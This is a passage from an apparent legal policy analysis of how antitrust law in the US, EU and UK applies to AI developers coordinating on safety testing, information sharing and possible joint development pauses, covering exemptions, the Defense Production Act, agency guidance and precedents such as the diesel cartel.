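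This design has the best chance of immunity. If Congress gave an agency those powers and the agency used them, a court could find the first two considerations in *Credit Suisse* satisfied. The other two would depend on the rule. If the agency approved a rule that no developer may train a more capable model until it can monitor the current one, a jury that awarded damages for the resulting delay would be punishing developers for obeying the agency. The rule would also fall within the statute's main purpose, which would be preventing catastrophes. A rule on minimum subscription prices would have a much weaker claim to immunity. Thomas wants Congress to write an antitrust exception for safety coordination into the law rather than rely on judges to infer immunity.

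Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body in July, with a board of independent technical experts. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the Trump administration was working on its own plan but that the SEC's role was unclear. Choosing an agency to supervise such a body is difficult. Thomas thinks the SEC knows how to supervise industry bodies but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He would build the supervisor around CAISI and move CAISI out of the standards institute that now houses it.

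Even CAISI might know less than the industry body it supervised. Thomas expects good AI engineers to cost about $1 million a year each, which the body could pay and a government agency generally could not. CAISI would need a few experts who could read the test records, repeat some tests and question the reasons for a rule, though it would not have to match the body's whole staff. An agency that approved every rule because it could not follow the reasoning would resemble the insurance regulators who checked only the arithmetic.

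Board composition matters too. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas's proposed AI body would also have a small majority of independent members, but each new one would need support from most of the industry members. If a state copied this arrangement, a plaintiff could argue that the veto gave the industry control, which is one of the problems Alito foresaw.

Constitutional law is another reason for strong supervision. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) opposes the proposal because it considers FINRA unconstitutional. Courts have not ruled that it is, but in 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the firm was likely to show that a private body could not hold such power without government review. An AI body that could shut down a developer would face the same objection.

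No such body exists yet, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the administration circulated a draft order calling for one. An executive order could set up an advisory group, but it could not repeal the Sherman Act. Unless an existing statute gave an agency authority over the body's rules, developers who followed them would be in much the same position as the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*.

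### What an excluded rival loses

Immunity would protect a safety body from valid lawsuits as well as meritless ones. If a North Carolina official had properly reviewed and approved the letters to the teeth whiteners under a clear state policy, the letters would have excluded the whiteners just as thoroughly, but the whiteners would have had no federal antitrust claim.

Suppose a supervised AI body wrongly refuses to certify a small developer's model, and the agency takes ten months to reverse the decision. The developer loses $10 million in profit. Under ordinary antitrust law, it could seek $30 million, three times its loss, plus legal fees if it proved that the exclusion was unlawful. If the body had immunity, the developer might receive only a certificate for an outdated model, and its larger competitors would keep the customers they had gained.

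Proving bad motives might not defeat immunity. In *City of Columbia v. Omni* (1991), a billboard company with more than 95% of the local market had close ties to city officials, who passed an ordinance that made it hard for a newcomer to put up signs. The Supreme Court held that an alleged conspiracy between the company and the officials did not remove the city's antitrust immunity. It reasoned that officials often agree to do what some private group wants, and that courts should not examine their motives whenever they do.

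A supervising agency can also be biased. Thomas notes that the president can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, so an administration could favour one developer or punish another. A punished developer could then only appeal to a court, and judges usually give agencies some latitude on technical questions.

Congress could partly make up for what excluded rivals would lose. It could make the agency decide appeals within 30 days, let a developer keep selling an existing model in the meantime unless the danger was urgent, and require compensation when the body had acted in bad faith. It could also limit immunity to decisions the agency had reviewed individually, so that developers could still sue over the rest.

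## Exemptions, safe harbours and agency guidance

AI developers can get some protection from antitrust law without a supervising agency. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an antitrust waiver suggests. The table ranks the main tools from strongest to weakest.

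| Tool | What it does | Effect on private lawsuits | Could it cover a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory exemption | Makes listed conduct lawful | Defeats them | Yes, if Congress includes pauses |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Gives companies a defence for following a plan that officials approved | Defeats most of them | Possibly |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Guarantees the rule of reason and can end treble damages | Makes them harder to win and less valuable | No |
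| Business review letter | The Justice Department states whether it currently intends to sue | None | Very unlikely |
| General guidelines | The agencies explain how they analyse agreements | None | Only by clarifying which legal test applies |

Suppose four frontier developers want to test whether each other's unreleased models would help with biological weapons. They also want to agree that if one model fails, all four will wait 30 days before releasing anything similar. Exemptions, safe harbours and agency guidance would each treat the tests and the wait differently.

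### A statutory exemption

Congress can exempt conduct from antitrust law entirely. In June 2026 Bob Latta, a Republican congressman from Ohio, drafted an exemption that would have covered both parts of the developers' plan. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would have let companies exchange information or assistance about a listed AI security risk. It would also have let them coordinate a delay if they first sent the attorney general and the FTC a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. The draft used the definition of antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, so the exemption would also have applied to state antitrust laws that are consistent with federal law.

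Under the draft, companies would lose the exemption if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The second test is much the same as the one courts apply under the rule of reason, so an agency could have withdrawn the exemption on the same grounds from which companies needed protection. A new administration might also object to a pause that its predecessor had tolerated, and the draft did not make clear whether the companies would then owe damages for what they had already done.

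The bill that Senators Schiff and Banks introduced in July requires notice only to the Justice Department. A House bill on the same subject, introduced the same day, went to the House Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914* (2026).

### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the government mobilise industry. One section allows officials to organise cooperation between competitors, in roughly four steps:

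1. The president, or an official acting for the president, finds that conditions may directly threaten national defence or preparations for it.
2. An official chairs the meetings at which companies draft an agreement, gives the Justice Department and the FTC advance notice, and has a verbatim transcript made.
3. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that the companies could not reasonably achieve its purpose with less harm to competition.
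4. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it.

A company that follows the approved agreement has a defence against federal and state antitrust suits, including private ones. It loses the defence if the plaintiff shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law. Officials encouraged the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* but did not give them formal approval of this kind.

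Shipping companies have long used these agreements to make vessels available to the military. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used one to coordinate the supply of masks, drugs and other medical goods during the pandemic.

The four developers could make a reasonable case for their tests, because the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure and preparing for emergencies. The 30-day wait would be harder to justify, because officials have used these agreements to get more ships or masks to where they were needed, and a pause would hold a product back. The section does not expressly require an agreement to increase supply, so a determined administration could try to use it for a pause. Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it, but this section is permanent. The developers would mainly need to persuade the president's officials to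 sponsor an agreement.

### The research and production statute

In the early 1980s, American companies complained that the threat of antitrust suits kept them from pooling research as their Japanese rivals did. Congress responded in 1984 with a law on joint research, which it extended to joint production in 1993. Under this law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a court must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the companies also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, plus interest and legal fees. A plaintiff who brings a frivolous case may have to pay the companies' fees.

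The limit on damages can matter a great deal to a cautious lawyer. Suppose the developers' joint tests could lead to a lawsuit over a $100 million loss, and their lawyers put the chance of losing at 5%. The expected cost is $15 million with treble damages but $5 million without them.

The tests would probably qualify. Felstead notes that the act's broad definition of a joint venture covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. The 30-day wait would not qualify, because the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress amend the act to allow restrictions tied to specific safety triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, under a process that is transparent, reviewable and time-limited.

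That amendment would free the developers from the per se rule, but under the rule of reason they would still have to show that the wait benefited competition, and *Professional Engineers* would still prevent them from relying on public safety alone. To protect them, Congress would have to tell courts to count safety as a benefit, or exempt the wait outright.

In 2004 Congress extended the act to organisations that develop standards. To qualify, an organisation must be open, balance its members' interests, give them due process and a right of appeal, and decide by consensus. Courts judge a qualifying organisation under the rule of reason, and if it notifies the agencies, it is liable only for single damages. The protection also covers interpreting a standard and checking whether products meet it.

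Companies that help write the standard do not get this protection. If the boiler case had arisen after 2004 and ASME had filed its notice, ASME would have owed Hydrolevel single damages, while McDonnell & Miller would still have faced treble damages for manipulating the process. The difference is justified because a company stands to profit from shutting out a rival and so needs a stronger deterrent. But it also means that a developer's lawyers may tell its engineers to stay away from a committee even when the committee itself faces little legal risk.

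The Frontier Model Forum would have difficulty qualifying as a standards organisation, because it selects its members and their representatives sit on its board. It could still notify the agencies of a particular research project. MLCommons, the consortium that developed the AILuminate test, has filed notices as a joint venture.

### Business review letters

A company that wants to know whether a plan is lawful can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may answer that it does not currently intend to sue, warn that it might sue, or decline to give a view. The FTC offers similar guidance through advisory opinions.

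The department has used these letters for arrangements much like the developers' tests. In October 2014 it told CyberPoint, a security company, that it did not intend to challenge a platform where businesses would share reports of cyberattacks. In July 2020 it gave a similar answer to six drug companies that wanted to exchange information about factories for COVID-19 antibody treatments. The companies had agreed not to exchange prices.

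A business review letter from the Justice Department does not bind private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or the FTC, and the department can change its mind. Such letters also cover only conduct that has not begun. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already been working together for several weeks by mid-September 2026, so they could not have asked for a letter about those talks. The department normally publishes requests and its replies, which may deter companies that want to discuss dangerous faults, although they can ask it to keep sensitive details confidential.

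A plan submitted to the Justice Department also has to be specific. In its charter, OpenAI promises that if another careful project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead. A promise merely to stop competing might be a decision by one company, Felstead notes, but the other project would presumably have to accept OpenAI's help, and the result could be an agreement to restrict output. OpenAI's promise would be difficult to submit because the charter leaves "careful" and "close" largely undefined and the details to individual agreements, so the department could say little about it until there was a particular agreement to judge.

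Business review letters from the Justice Department often take months. During the pandemic, the department and the FTC promised to answer requests about public health within seven days. AI developers would need a response time closer to that, because the model they want to test could be replaced before a six-month review ends.

### The missing guidelines

In April 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on how they judged collaborations between competitors. The guidelines included two "safety zones", within which the agencies would not normally challenge an agreement unless it was illegal per se or clearly harmful. One covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of each affected market. The other covered joint research when at least three independent competitors had the resources and incentive to do comparable research.

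The six members of the Frontier Model Forum would probably have been too large for the first zone. They might have qualified for the second, depending on whether the agencies counted SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese developers as comparable. Neither zone would have covered a naked agreement to delay models.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. According to Felstead, the agencies said the guidelines relied on outdated policies and no longer reflected how courts applied the Sherman Act. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the commission's chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

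On 23 February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into whether to write new guidelines. In April the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, asked them to declare genuine AI research ventures presumptively procompetitive if the companies reasonably limited their scope, for example to research, testing and validation. According to Felstead, several other submissions asked for protection for safety work between AI developers. Felstead wants the agencies to explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason.

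A presumption in favour of testing would be sensible, but the agencies would have to define testing carefully, because a "validation" programme in which no member may release a model until the others approve is effectively an agreement to pause releases. A shared laboratory that publishes its methods raises few concerns.

Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that he was open to "creative solutions" and "nuanced new approaches", as long as the division could still stop unlawful collaboration. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that when asked about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic working together against Chinese copying, he declined to discuss the case and said only that his team monitored the area. A week later the White House promised to promote wider information sharing among American developers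 to stop such copying, according to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). The companies had political encouragement to share information but no formal guidance on how to do it lawfully.

The agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines by early December. Even if they did, the developers would still be exposed to private suits. Judges have often treated agency guidelines as persuasive, so a clear passage on joint testing might help a company defend itself. But as Felstead points out, state attorneys general do not have to follow the federal agencies' decisions about whom to sue.

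### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei's September request was fairly modest as worded. According to Huamani, he wrote that it would help if the government mediated "or at least enable[d]" safety discussions between AI companies. Officials would not have to take part in the discussions, but the government would need to permit them through a narrow waiver.

American law has no simple waiver of this kind. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but it cannot cancel a subscriber's right to sue under the Clayton Act. To protect the companies from a case like *Buist*, the government would need a new statute or an approved agreement under the Defense Production Act. If the companies wanted to slow the development of their models together, a waiver would have to cover that as well as their discussions.

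Ferguson gave the first public sign of how the administration might respond, on 15 September at Georgetown University. He said that he was speaking personally and that President Trump would set AI policy, and he did not name Anthropic. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that when companies ask for both regulations and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought they were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

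Ferguson was right to worry about the combination. An agreement among four companies to slow down normally weakens when a fifth company catches up and wins their customers. If an expensive licensing rule keeps the fifth company out, the four can stay slow for much longer. His objection is weaker against an exemption that only lets companies warn each other about attacks, because a barrier to entry would not make such warnings more profitable. Ferguson's vote to keep the old guidelines suggests he may accept clearer guidance while opposing an exemption.

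The administration's "moat-digging" charge followed in October. According to Law360, the companies are asking both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. That is a much larger request than permission for some safety conversations, and much of the public argument has confused the two. The charge is also slightly misdirected, because a joint slowdown threatens customers more clearly than it threatens newcomers.

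The Justice Department had rejected a related argument before the dispute over pacing began. MLex's *US DOJ's Slater sees no antitrust exemption for AI firms* reports that Gail Slater, who led the antitrust division before Assefi, did not think AI companies' importance to national security justified an exemption. PYMNTS quotes her telling a conference on smaller technology companies, "We don't want an economy of monopolies and oligopolies." She was answering companies that wanted more freedom to grow, so her remarks do not show how she would have responded to a request to slow down.

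Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao attack the exemption from a different political direction. In the Washington Monthly, they call it a ruse but accept that companies may need to hold safety talks. They propose structuring those talks under existing law until "real leadership arrives in Washington". They therefore disagree with Amodei mainly about whether rivals need immunity to hold such talks.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether existing law was good enough or companies needed an exemption or guidance. The most common answer was to reject an exemption but welcome guidance. One contributor asked for "prompt (!)" replies to requests for business review letters and warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than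 Congress can repeal a law. A third wanted direct regulation of AI developers, arguing that the companies had already shown that their incentives did not lead them to put safety first.

At least one contributor favoured an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, warning of a "slippery slope" without it. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose the panel and published the answers without names, so they are useful as arguments but not as a survey of the profession. Still, one might have expected a business group to find more support for an exemption.

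The contributors prefer guidance, but agencies can easily withdraw it even after companies have come to rely on it. The agencies dropped the 2000 guidelines after nearly 25 years. A developer planning a five-year testing programme would reasonably want something more durable, such as the research statute's limit on damages.

### Does legal uncertainty prevent safety work?

Supporters of an exemption often say that fear of antitrust law stops companies from cooperating on safety. The evidence for this comes mostly from the companies and their advisers. Felstead notes that Anthropic has said clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how developers can work together on safety standards. Meserole gave a more specific example in his testimony, saying that the Forum's members had not discussed how to stop distillation. But outsiders cannot see the legal advice behind that decision,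 and a company that does not want to help a rival could use such advice as an excuse.

The 2025 cross-tests of released models and the Forum's exchanges of jailbreaks went ahead without a special exemption, though the 2015 cybersecurity law may have covered part of the sharing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also held weeks of private talks without a waiver.

The companies have mostly done the work that carries little legal risk. They have not announced joint tests of unreleased models, and no group of them has publicly adopted a binding pause. One would expect this pattern if antitrust law deterred them, but also if they wanted to keep their best models secret and stay ahead.

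Earlier laws offer only modest support for the claim. Companies registered several hundred ventures under the research statute in its first fifteen years, but nobody knows how many they would have formed anyway. The legal protection in the 2015 cybersecurity law stayed the same between 2020 and 2022, yet the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% over that period. The inspector general partly blamed weak efforts to recruit and keep participants.

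When lawyers stop engineers from describing a jailbreak to a rival, the public loses a safeguard and competition gains almost nothing. But antitrust law is doing what Congress designed it to do when it deters four companies from agreeing to hold back better models. Supporters of such a pause have to argue that Congress should make an exception.

The agencies could, with little effort, test the claim that antitrust uncertainty deters developers from joint safety testing. They could publish a favourable business review letter on joint tests of unreleased models, with an independent tester keeping release plans secret. If the developers then began joint testing, uncertainty had probably been holding them back. If they still did nothing, Congress would have less reason to think that an exemption would change their behaviour.

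### Keeping an exemption narrow

In 2007 the Antitrust Modernization Commission, a panel created by Congress, recommended that lawmakers grant exemptions rarely. It said companies should first show that antitrust law would forbid the conduct and that the conduct served a goal more important than competition. Sharing a warning about a jailbreak would usually fail the first test because it is probably already lawful. An agreement to pause is more likely to need an exemption, but it also does more harm to competition.

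In a 2006 law on pandemic preparedness, Congress wrote a narrow antitrust exemption that allowed the health department to hold meetings with companies developing vaccines and other countermeasures. The department had to chair the meetings and keep transcripts, the attorney general reviewed any resulting agreement, and the authority had an expiry date. An AI exemption could use similar limits, though each works better against some abuses than others.

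The law should list the conduct it permits as well as the dangers that conduct may address. Latta's draft listed the dangers in detail but allowed companies to coordinate delays or other limits on almost any stage of AI development. A developer could connect nearly any new model to a risk of cyberattacks. A tighter law might permit companies to exchange test results and wait up to 30 days after a failed test, which would leave little room for a general slowdown. To prevent exclusion, it would also have to rule out joint refusals to host, insure or supply another developer. Latta's draft did not permit boycotts under its exemption for sharing information, but it did not apply that limit to coordinated delays.

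**Government presence.** Executives are less likely to discuss prices or launch dates in front of an antitrust official. The official needs a technical adviser, because a remark about when a training run will finish can reveal a launch date to competitors without the official noticing. An official's presence does much less to prevent exclusion, since officials can meet the largest companies and overlook the rest. In August 2026 the White House reviewed a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but would not publish it. Smaller developers objected, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding which companies would get a head start. Latta would have required notice to officials but not their presence at the meetings.

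A verbatim transcript of members' discussions would discourage executives from making side deals, and a court could later use it to check whether a pause had grown beyond its original purpose. An excluded developer could use it to show that members had discussed its prices instead of its safeguards, but only if the developer knew there was a record to request. Latta would have kept the notices of planned delays from the public, so a small company might never have learned why three suppliers had postponed a product it needed. The government could instead promptly publish a short notice that leaves out the dangerous technical details.

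**Open access.** Small developers should be able to receive warnings and use shared tests for a fee they can afford. Of the measures listed, this one best protects against exclusion, but it can make collusion worse if it brings every competitor into the same pause. Congress could avoid that by opening the warnings to any developer able to keep the information secure and limiting the pause to developers whose models plausibly share the dangerous fault. Latta's draft did not guarantee small companies access to either.

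An exemption needs a time limit on each pause and an expiry date for the law itself. If each pause ended after 30 days unless companies presented new evidence to extend it, they could not turn a brief safety check into a year without competition. The expiry date would make Congress examine the records before renewing the law. Neither limit would do much for a small developer that lost its main customers in the first month, so such a developer would still need a quick appeal.

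Latta's draft had no expiry date. The 2015 cybersecurity law has the opposite problem, because it is extended only a few months at a time. A fixed term of three years, with an independent review in the third year, would give developers time to set up a testing programme and give Congress some evidence about whether developers had used the exemption to make models safer or to compete less.

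## How European and UK competition law differs

An American exemption would not protect AI developers in Europe, where they sell the same models. Congress exempted associations of exporters from the Sherman Act in 1918, and several American makers of wood pulp belonged to one. When the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, accused these companies of coordinating prices, they argued that Europe was interfering with American policy. The Court of Justice, the EU's top court, rejected this argument in 1988 because American law allowed the association but did not require it, so the companies could have obeyed both sets of rules. EU law applied because they had carried out their pricing agreement by selling in Europe.

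The exemption that Senators Schiff and Banks propose would also allow a joint delay without requiring one. A company can charge different prices in different countries, but it usually trains a model once for the whole world, so if four developers jointly postponed training under an American exemption, European customers would have to wait too.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. Customers can also sue in national courts, though they recover only their actual losses.

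Amodei could not simply ask the European Commission for the waiver he wants from the US government. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, so companies must now judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful. The Commission kept the power to declare, on its own initiative, that the ban on anticompetitive agreements does not apply to a particular agreement, but did not use it for the next two decades.

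### What Article 101 forbids

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between companies, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. The rules of a safety body run by AI developers would therefore count as decisions by an association. The treaty's examples of forbidden conduct include limiting "technical development", and pacing AI development fits that description quite well.

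A concerted practice can be easier to prove than an American conspiracy. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone companies, the Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough. Courts presume that a company that stays in the market uses what it has learned about its rivals' plans. One call in which developers revealed their release dates could therefore cause them serious legal problems.

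Public statements are safer. The wood pulp producers had announced similar prices in advance. In 1993 the Court annulled most of the Commission's findings against them, because parallel conduct proves coordination only if nothing else plausibly explains it. The defendants in *Buist* could make the same argument in Europe about their endorsements of Amodei's essay.

European courts first ask whether an agreement restricts competition "by object", meaning that it is so harmful by nature that nobody has to prove its effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023) lists price fixing, limits on production capacity and the division of customers as the main examples. Judges look at the agreement's content, context and objective aims, and good intentions do not rule out a restriction by object. If the agreement is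 not restrictive by object, the authority or plaintiff must show a restriction "by effect", which means comparing the market with what it would have been without the agreement and finding an appreciable difference.

Good intentions do little to protect an agreement that restricts competition under EU law. Ireland's main beef processors had far more capacity than they needed, so they planned to cut it by about a quarter, with the companies that stayed in business paying those that left. In 2008 the Court of Justice held that the plan restricted competition by object, even if its purpose was to rescue the industry from a crisis. An agreement among AI developers to train fewer or weaker models would face the same objection.

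A restriction by object resembles a per se violation, but European companies can still defend it. Under Article 101(3), they must prove four things:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Users receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
4. The agreement does not let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

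An agreement that fails any one of the conditions does not qualify for the exemption. The benefits must be real improvements in the market, not just savings for the companies, and must outweigh the harm to competition. An agreement to slow AI development in general would struggle to meet even the first condition, since its direct effect is less technical progress.

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) was among the first papers to apply these rules to AI. It examined fourteen forms of cooperation, including proposals that developers share "windfall" profits and help one another instead of racing, and concluded that several could infringe Article 101. The paper is still a useful warning, but it predates the EU's main decision on technical cooperation, two major rulings on private regulators, and new guidelines on agreements between competitors.

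### Private rules with a public purpose

European courts have more room than American ones to consider a public aim. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice upheld a Dutch bar rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule reduced competition, but the bar could reasonably think that lawyers needed it to stay independent and keep their clients' secrets.

*Meca-Medina* (2006) extended this reasoning to sport. Two long-distance swimmers, banned after testing positive for the steroid nandrolone, argued that the permitted limit was too low. The Court upheld the anti-doping rules because they protected athletes' health and fair competition, and the swimmers had not shown that the limit was excessive.

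An association that relies on these cases has to show that it is pursuing a legitimate public aim, and that its methods are necessary and restrict competition no more than the aim requires. A 2014 case about Italian road haulage shows how demanding this test can be. A body made up mainly of industry representatives had set minimum costs for haulage contracts, supposedly to stop hauliers from skimping on road safety. The American engineers in *Professional Engineers* had made much the same argument about fees. The Court of Justice considered the safety argument rather than refusing to hear it, but found the link between minimum costs and safety too weak. Rules on working hours, rest and speed protected drivers more directly, and a haulier had no chance to prove that it could operate safely for less.

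In December 2023 the Court limited the *Wouters* approach in two sports cases. One concerned the Super League, a breakaway competition that twelve leading football clubs had announced in 2021. FIFA and UEFA, the world and European football authorities, threatened to punish clubs and players who took part. Both ran their own competitions, so they were deciding whether a competitor could enter their market.

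The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that football needs common rules and that prior approval can be legitimate. But FIFA and UEFA had no clear criteria or procedures for granting it, so their rules restricted competition by object and also abused a dominant position. A body cannot use *Wouters* to defend a restriction by object, however worthy its purpose, and must instead meet the four conditions of Article 101(3), which are stricter. The Court did not say that anyone had to approve the Super League.

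The International Skating Union case, decided the same day, concerned rules that threatened speed skaters with severe bans for entering unauthorised events. *Showing anti-competitiveness the red card*, by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, reports that the Commission condemned these rules in 2017. The Court of Justice agreed, and also held that forcing skaters to take disputes to a private tribunal in Switzerland made the problem worse, because EU courts could not properly review the tribunal's decisions.

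These rulings would matter to any safety body whose members sell AI and also decide which other models can reach customers. The body would have to publish precise criteria before applying them, decide within reasonable time limits, and make penalties proportionate. Applying the same test to everyone might not be enough, because the Court said that identical requirements can discriminate if a newcomer would find them excessively difficult to meet. That could apply to a laboratory trial that only large developers can afford. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* established that unfair procedure does not by itself make an exclusion unlawful in the United States, but in Europe a powerful body can break the law just by keeping unrestricted discretion to exclude its competitors.

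### The diesel cartel

The Commission's 2021 decision about German carmakers is the closest European precedent for an agreement on safety technology. It resembles the American smog case of 1969, except that the German carmakers acknowledged taking part in a cartel, while the American ones settled without admitting wrongdoing.

Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by spraying it with AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water that helps turn harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust more thoroughly, but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) describes how, from June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (including Audi and Porsche) coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills, and exchanged estimates of average AdBlue consumption.

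Each company now knew roughly how far its rivals would go beyond the legal minimum in cutting pollution, which the Commission called "over-fulfilment", according to DieselNet, a site about diesel engines. None had to worry that a competitor would advertise a much cleaner car. The companies had not agreed to break the legal pollution limits, and the Commission's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, described the case as "legitimate technical cooperation" that "went wrong", as quoted in CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*.

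The Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW about €373 million, a total of about €875 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The law firm Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case* notes a 20% reduction for all the carmakers. The reduction was an allowance for novelty, because this was the first EU cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development. AI developers could hardly expect the same allowance. The companies settled, so no court has tested the Commission's reasoning in this case.

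The Commission's competition department also sent the carmakers a letter listing eight kinds of cooperation that it saw no reason to investigate further. The letter is not a formal decision, but its reasons are unusually practical. The last column gives rough AI equivalents.

| Cooperation between the carmakers | Why the department accepted it | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A joint software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company configured it for its own cars | Shared software for running safety tests |
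| Focusing joint research on liquid systems | Each could still develop other technology | Joint research on one kind of monitor |
| A standard filler neck | Any bottle or pump would fit, which saved money | A common format for incident reports |
| Minimum requirements for parts | Each could demand higher quality | Minimum safeguards |
| Quality standards for AdBlue | One product would suit every car | Quality standards for test data |
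| Common warnings to refill | Few customers would choose a car for its warnings | Common warnings to users |
| Planning a refill network | They shared only anonymous, combined data on demand | Planning a shared laboratory |
| A common position on future laws | It was only for influencing legislation | Joint lobbying |

AI developers take much less legal risk by agreeing on a minimum standard than by agreeing not to exceed it. Suppose five developers agree to test every model with at least 1,000 dangerous requests. A developer that wants to use 10,000 can still do so and advertise the result. If the five instead promise that none will use more than 1,000, they remove the reason to build a better test. They could face similar legal risk without an explicit promise if each told the others that it planned to do only what the EU's AI Act requires.

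### Guidelines that could serve as models

In its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), the European Commission explains how it assesses cooperation between competitors. An ordinary technical standard normally raises no competition problem if anyone affected can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and outsiders can use it on fair terms. Many AI safety standards could meet these conditions without special treatment.

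The guidelines also have a chapter on sustainability. Companies can share a database of suppliers' environmental records, for example, because this does not reduce competition between them, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?* explains. For standards that might reduce competition, the chapter offers a "soft safe harbour" with six conditions:

1. All interested competitors can take part in a transparent process.
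2. Companies outside the agreement do not have to comply.
3. Participants can apply higher standards.
4. They exchange only the sensitive information they need.
5. Outsiders have fair access to the result.
6. The standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants have no more than 20% of any affected market.

The diesel cartel would have failed the third condition. The leading AI developers together would probably hold more than 20% of the market, so they would have to show that their standard did not make models much more expensive or much worse.

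AI safety does not fit easily into the guidelines' chapter on sustainability. The guidelines take a broad view of sustainability, based on the United Nations' development goals, according to IEU Monitoring. A developer might argue that protecting a power grid from an AI attack supports resilient infrastructure, but would find it harder to describe a test for deceptive models as a sustainability measure. The Commission could avoid this argument by writing a similar safe harbour for AI safety.

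*Sustainability Agreements in the EU* (Kloub, Carroll and Dainesi Signoret, 2023) argues that most genuine sustainability agreements would be assessed for their effects rather than automatically condemned as restrictions by object. That would help developers defend a common safety test, but it would help much less with a pause, because an agreement to limit output or technical development is a familiar kind of cartel, whatever the companies call it.

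The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British competition law, went further in its green agreements guidance of October 2023. Britain's Competition Act contains a ban much like Article 101 and the same four conditions for exemption. Normally, customers in the affected market must receive enough of the benefit to make up for their losses. For agreements that fight climate change, the CMA also counts benefits to other people in the UK.

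This difference could decide a case about AI. Suppose a safety agreement costs British AI customers £300 million a year through higher prices and delays, but prevents an expected £500 million of damage across the whole population. If the customers receive 40% of that protection, worth £200 million, they are still £100 million worse off, so the agreement fails the usual test. Under the climate approach, the whole £500 million counts, and the agreement passes this part of the test. If almost everyone used AI, the two approaches would give nearly the same answer.

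The CMA justified its special treatment of climate change partly by the size of the threat, and advocates of AI safety could make the same argument about catastrophic risks. But Britain also has a legally binding target for cutting emissions, which gives the CMA some basis for deciding how much the benefit matters. Parliament has set no such target for AI risk, and estimates of that risk vary enormously. The guidance would transfer more easily to a narrow agreement with measurable benefits, such as blocking a known method of attack, than to a general slowdown.

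The CMA also invites companies to discuss green agreements with it before starting them. It does not expect to fine companies that disclosed the relevant facts and dealt with any concerns it raised, although customers could still sue. AI developers would benefit from the same offer, particularly for joint tests of unreleased models.

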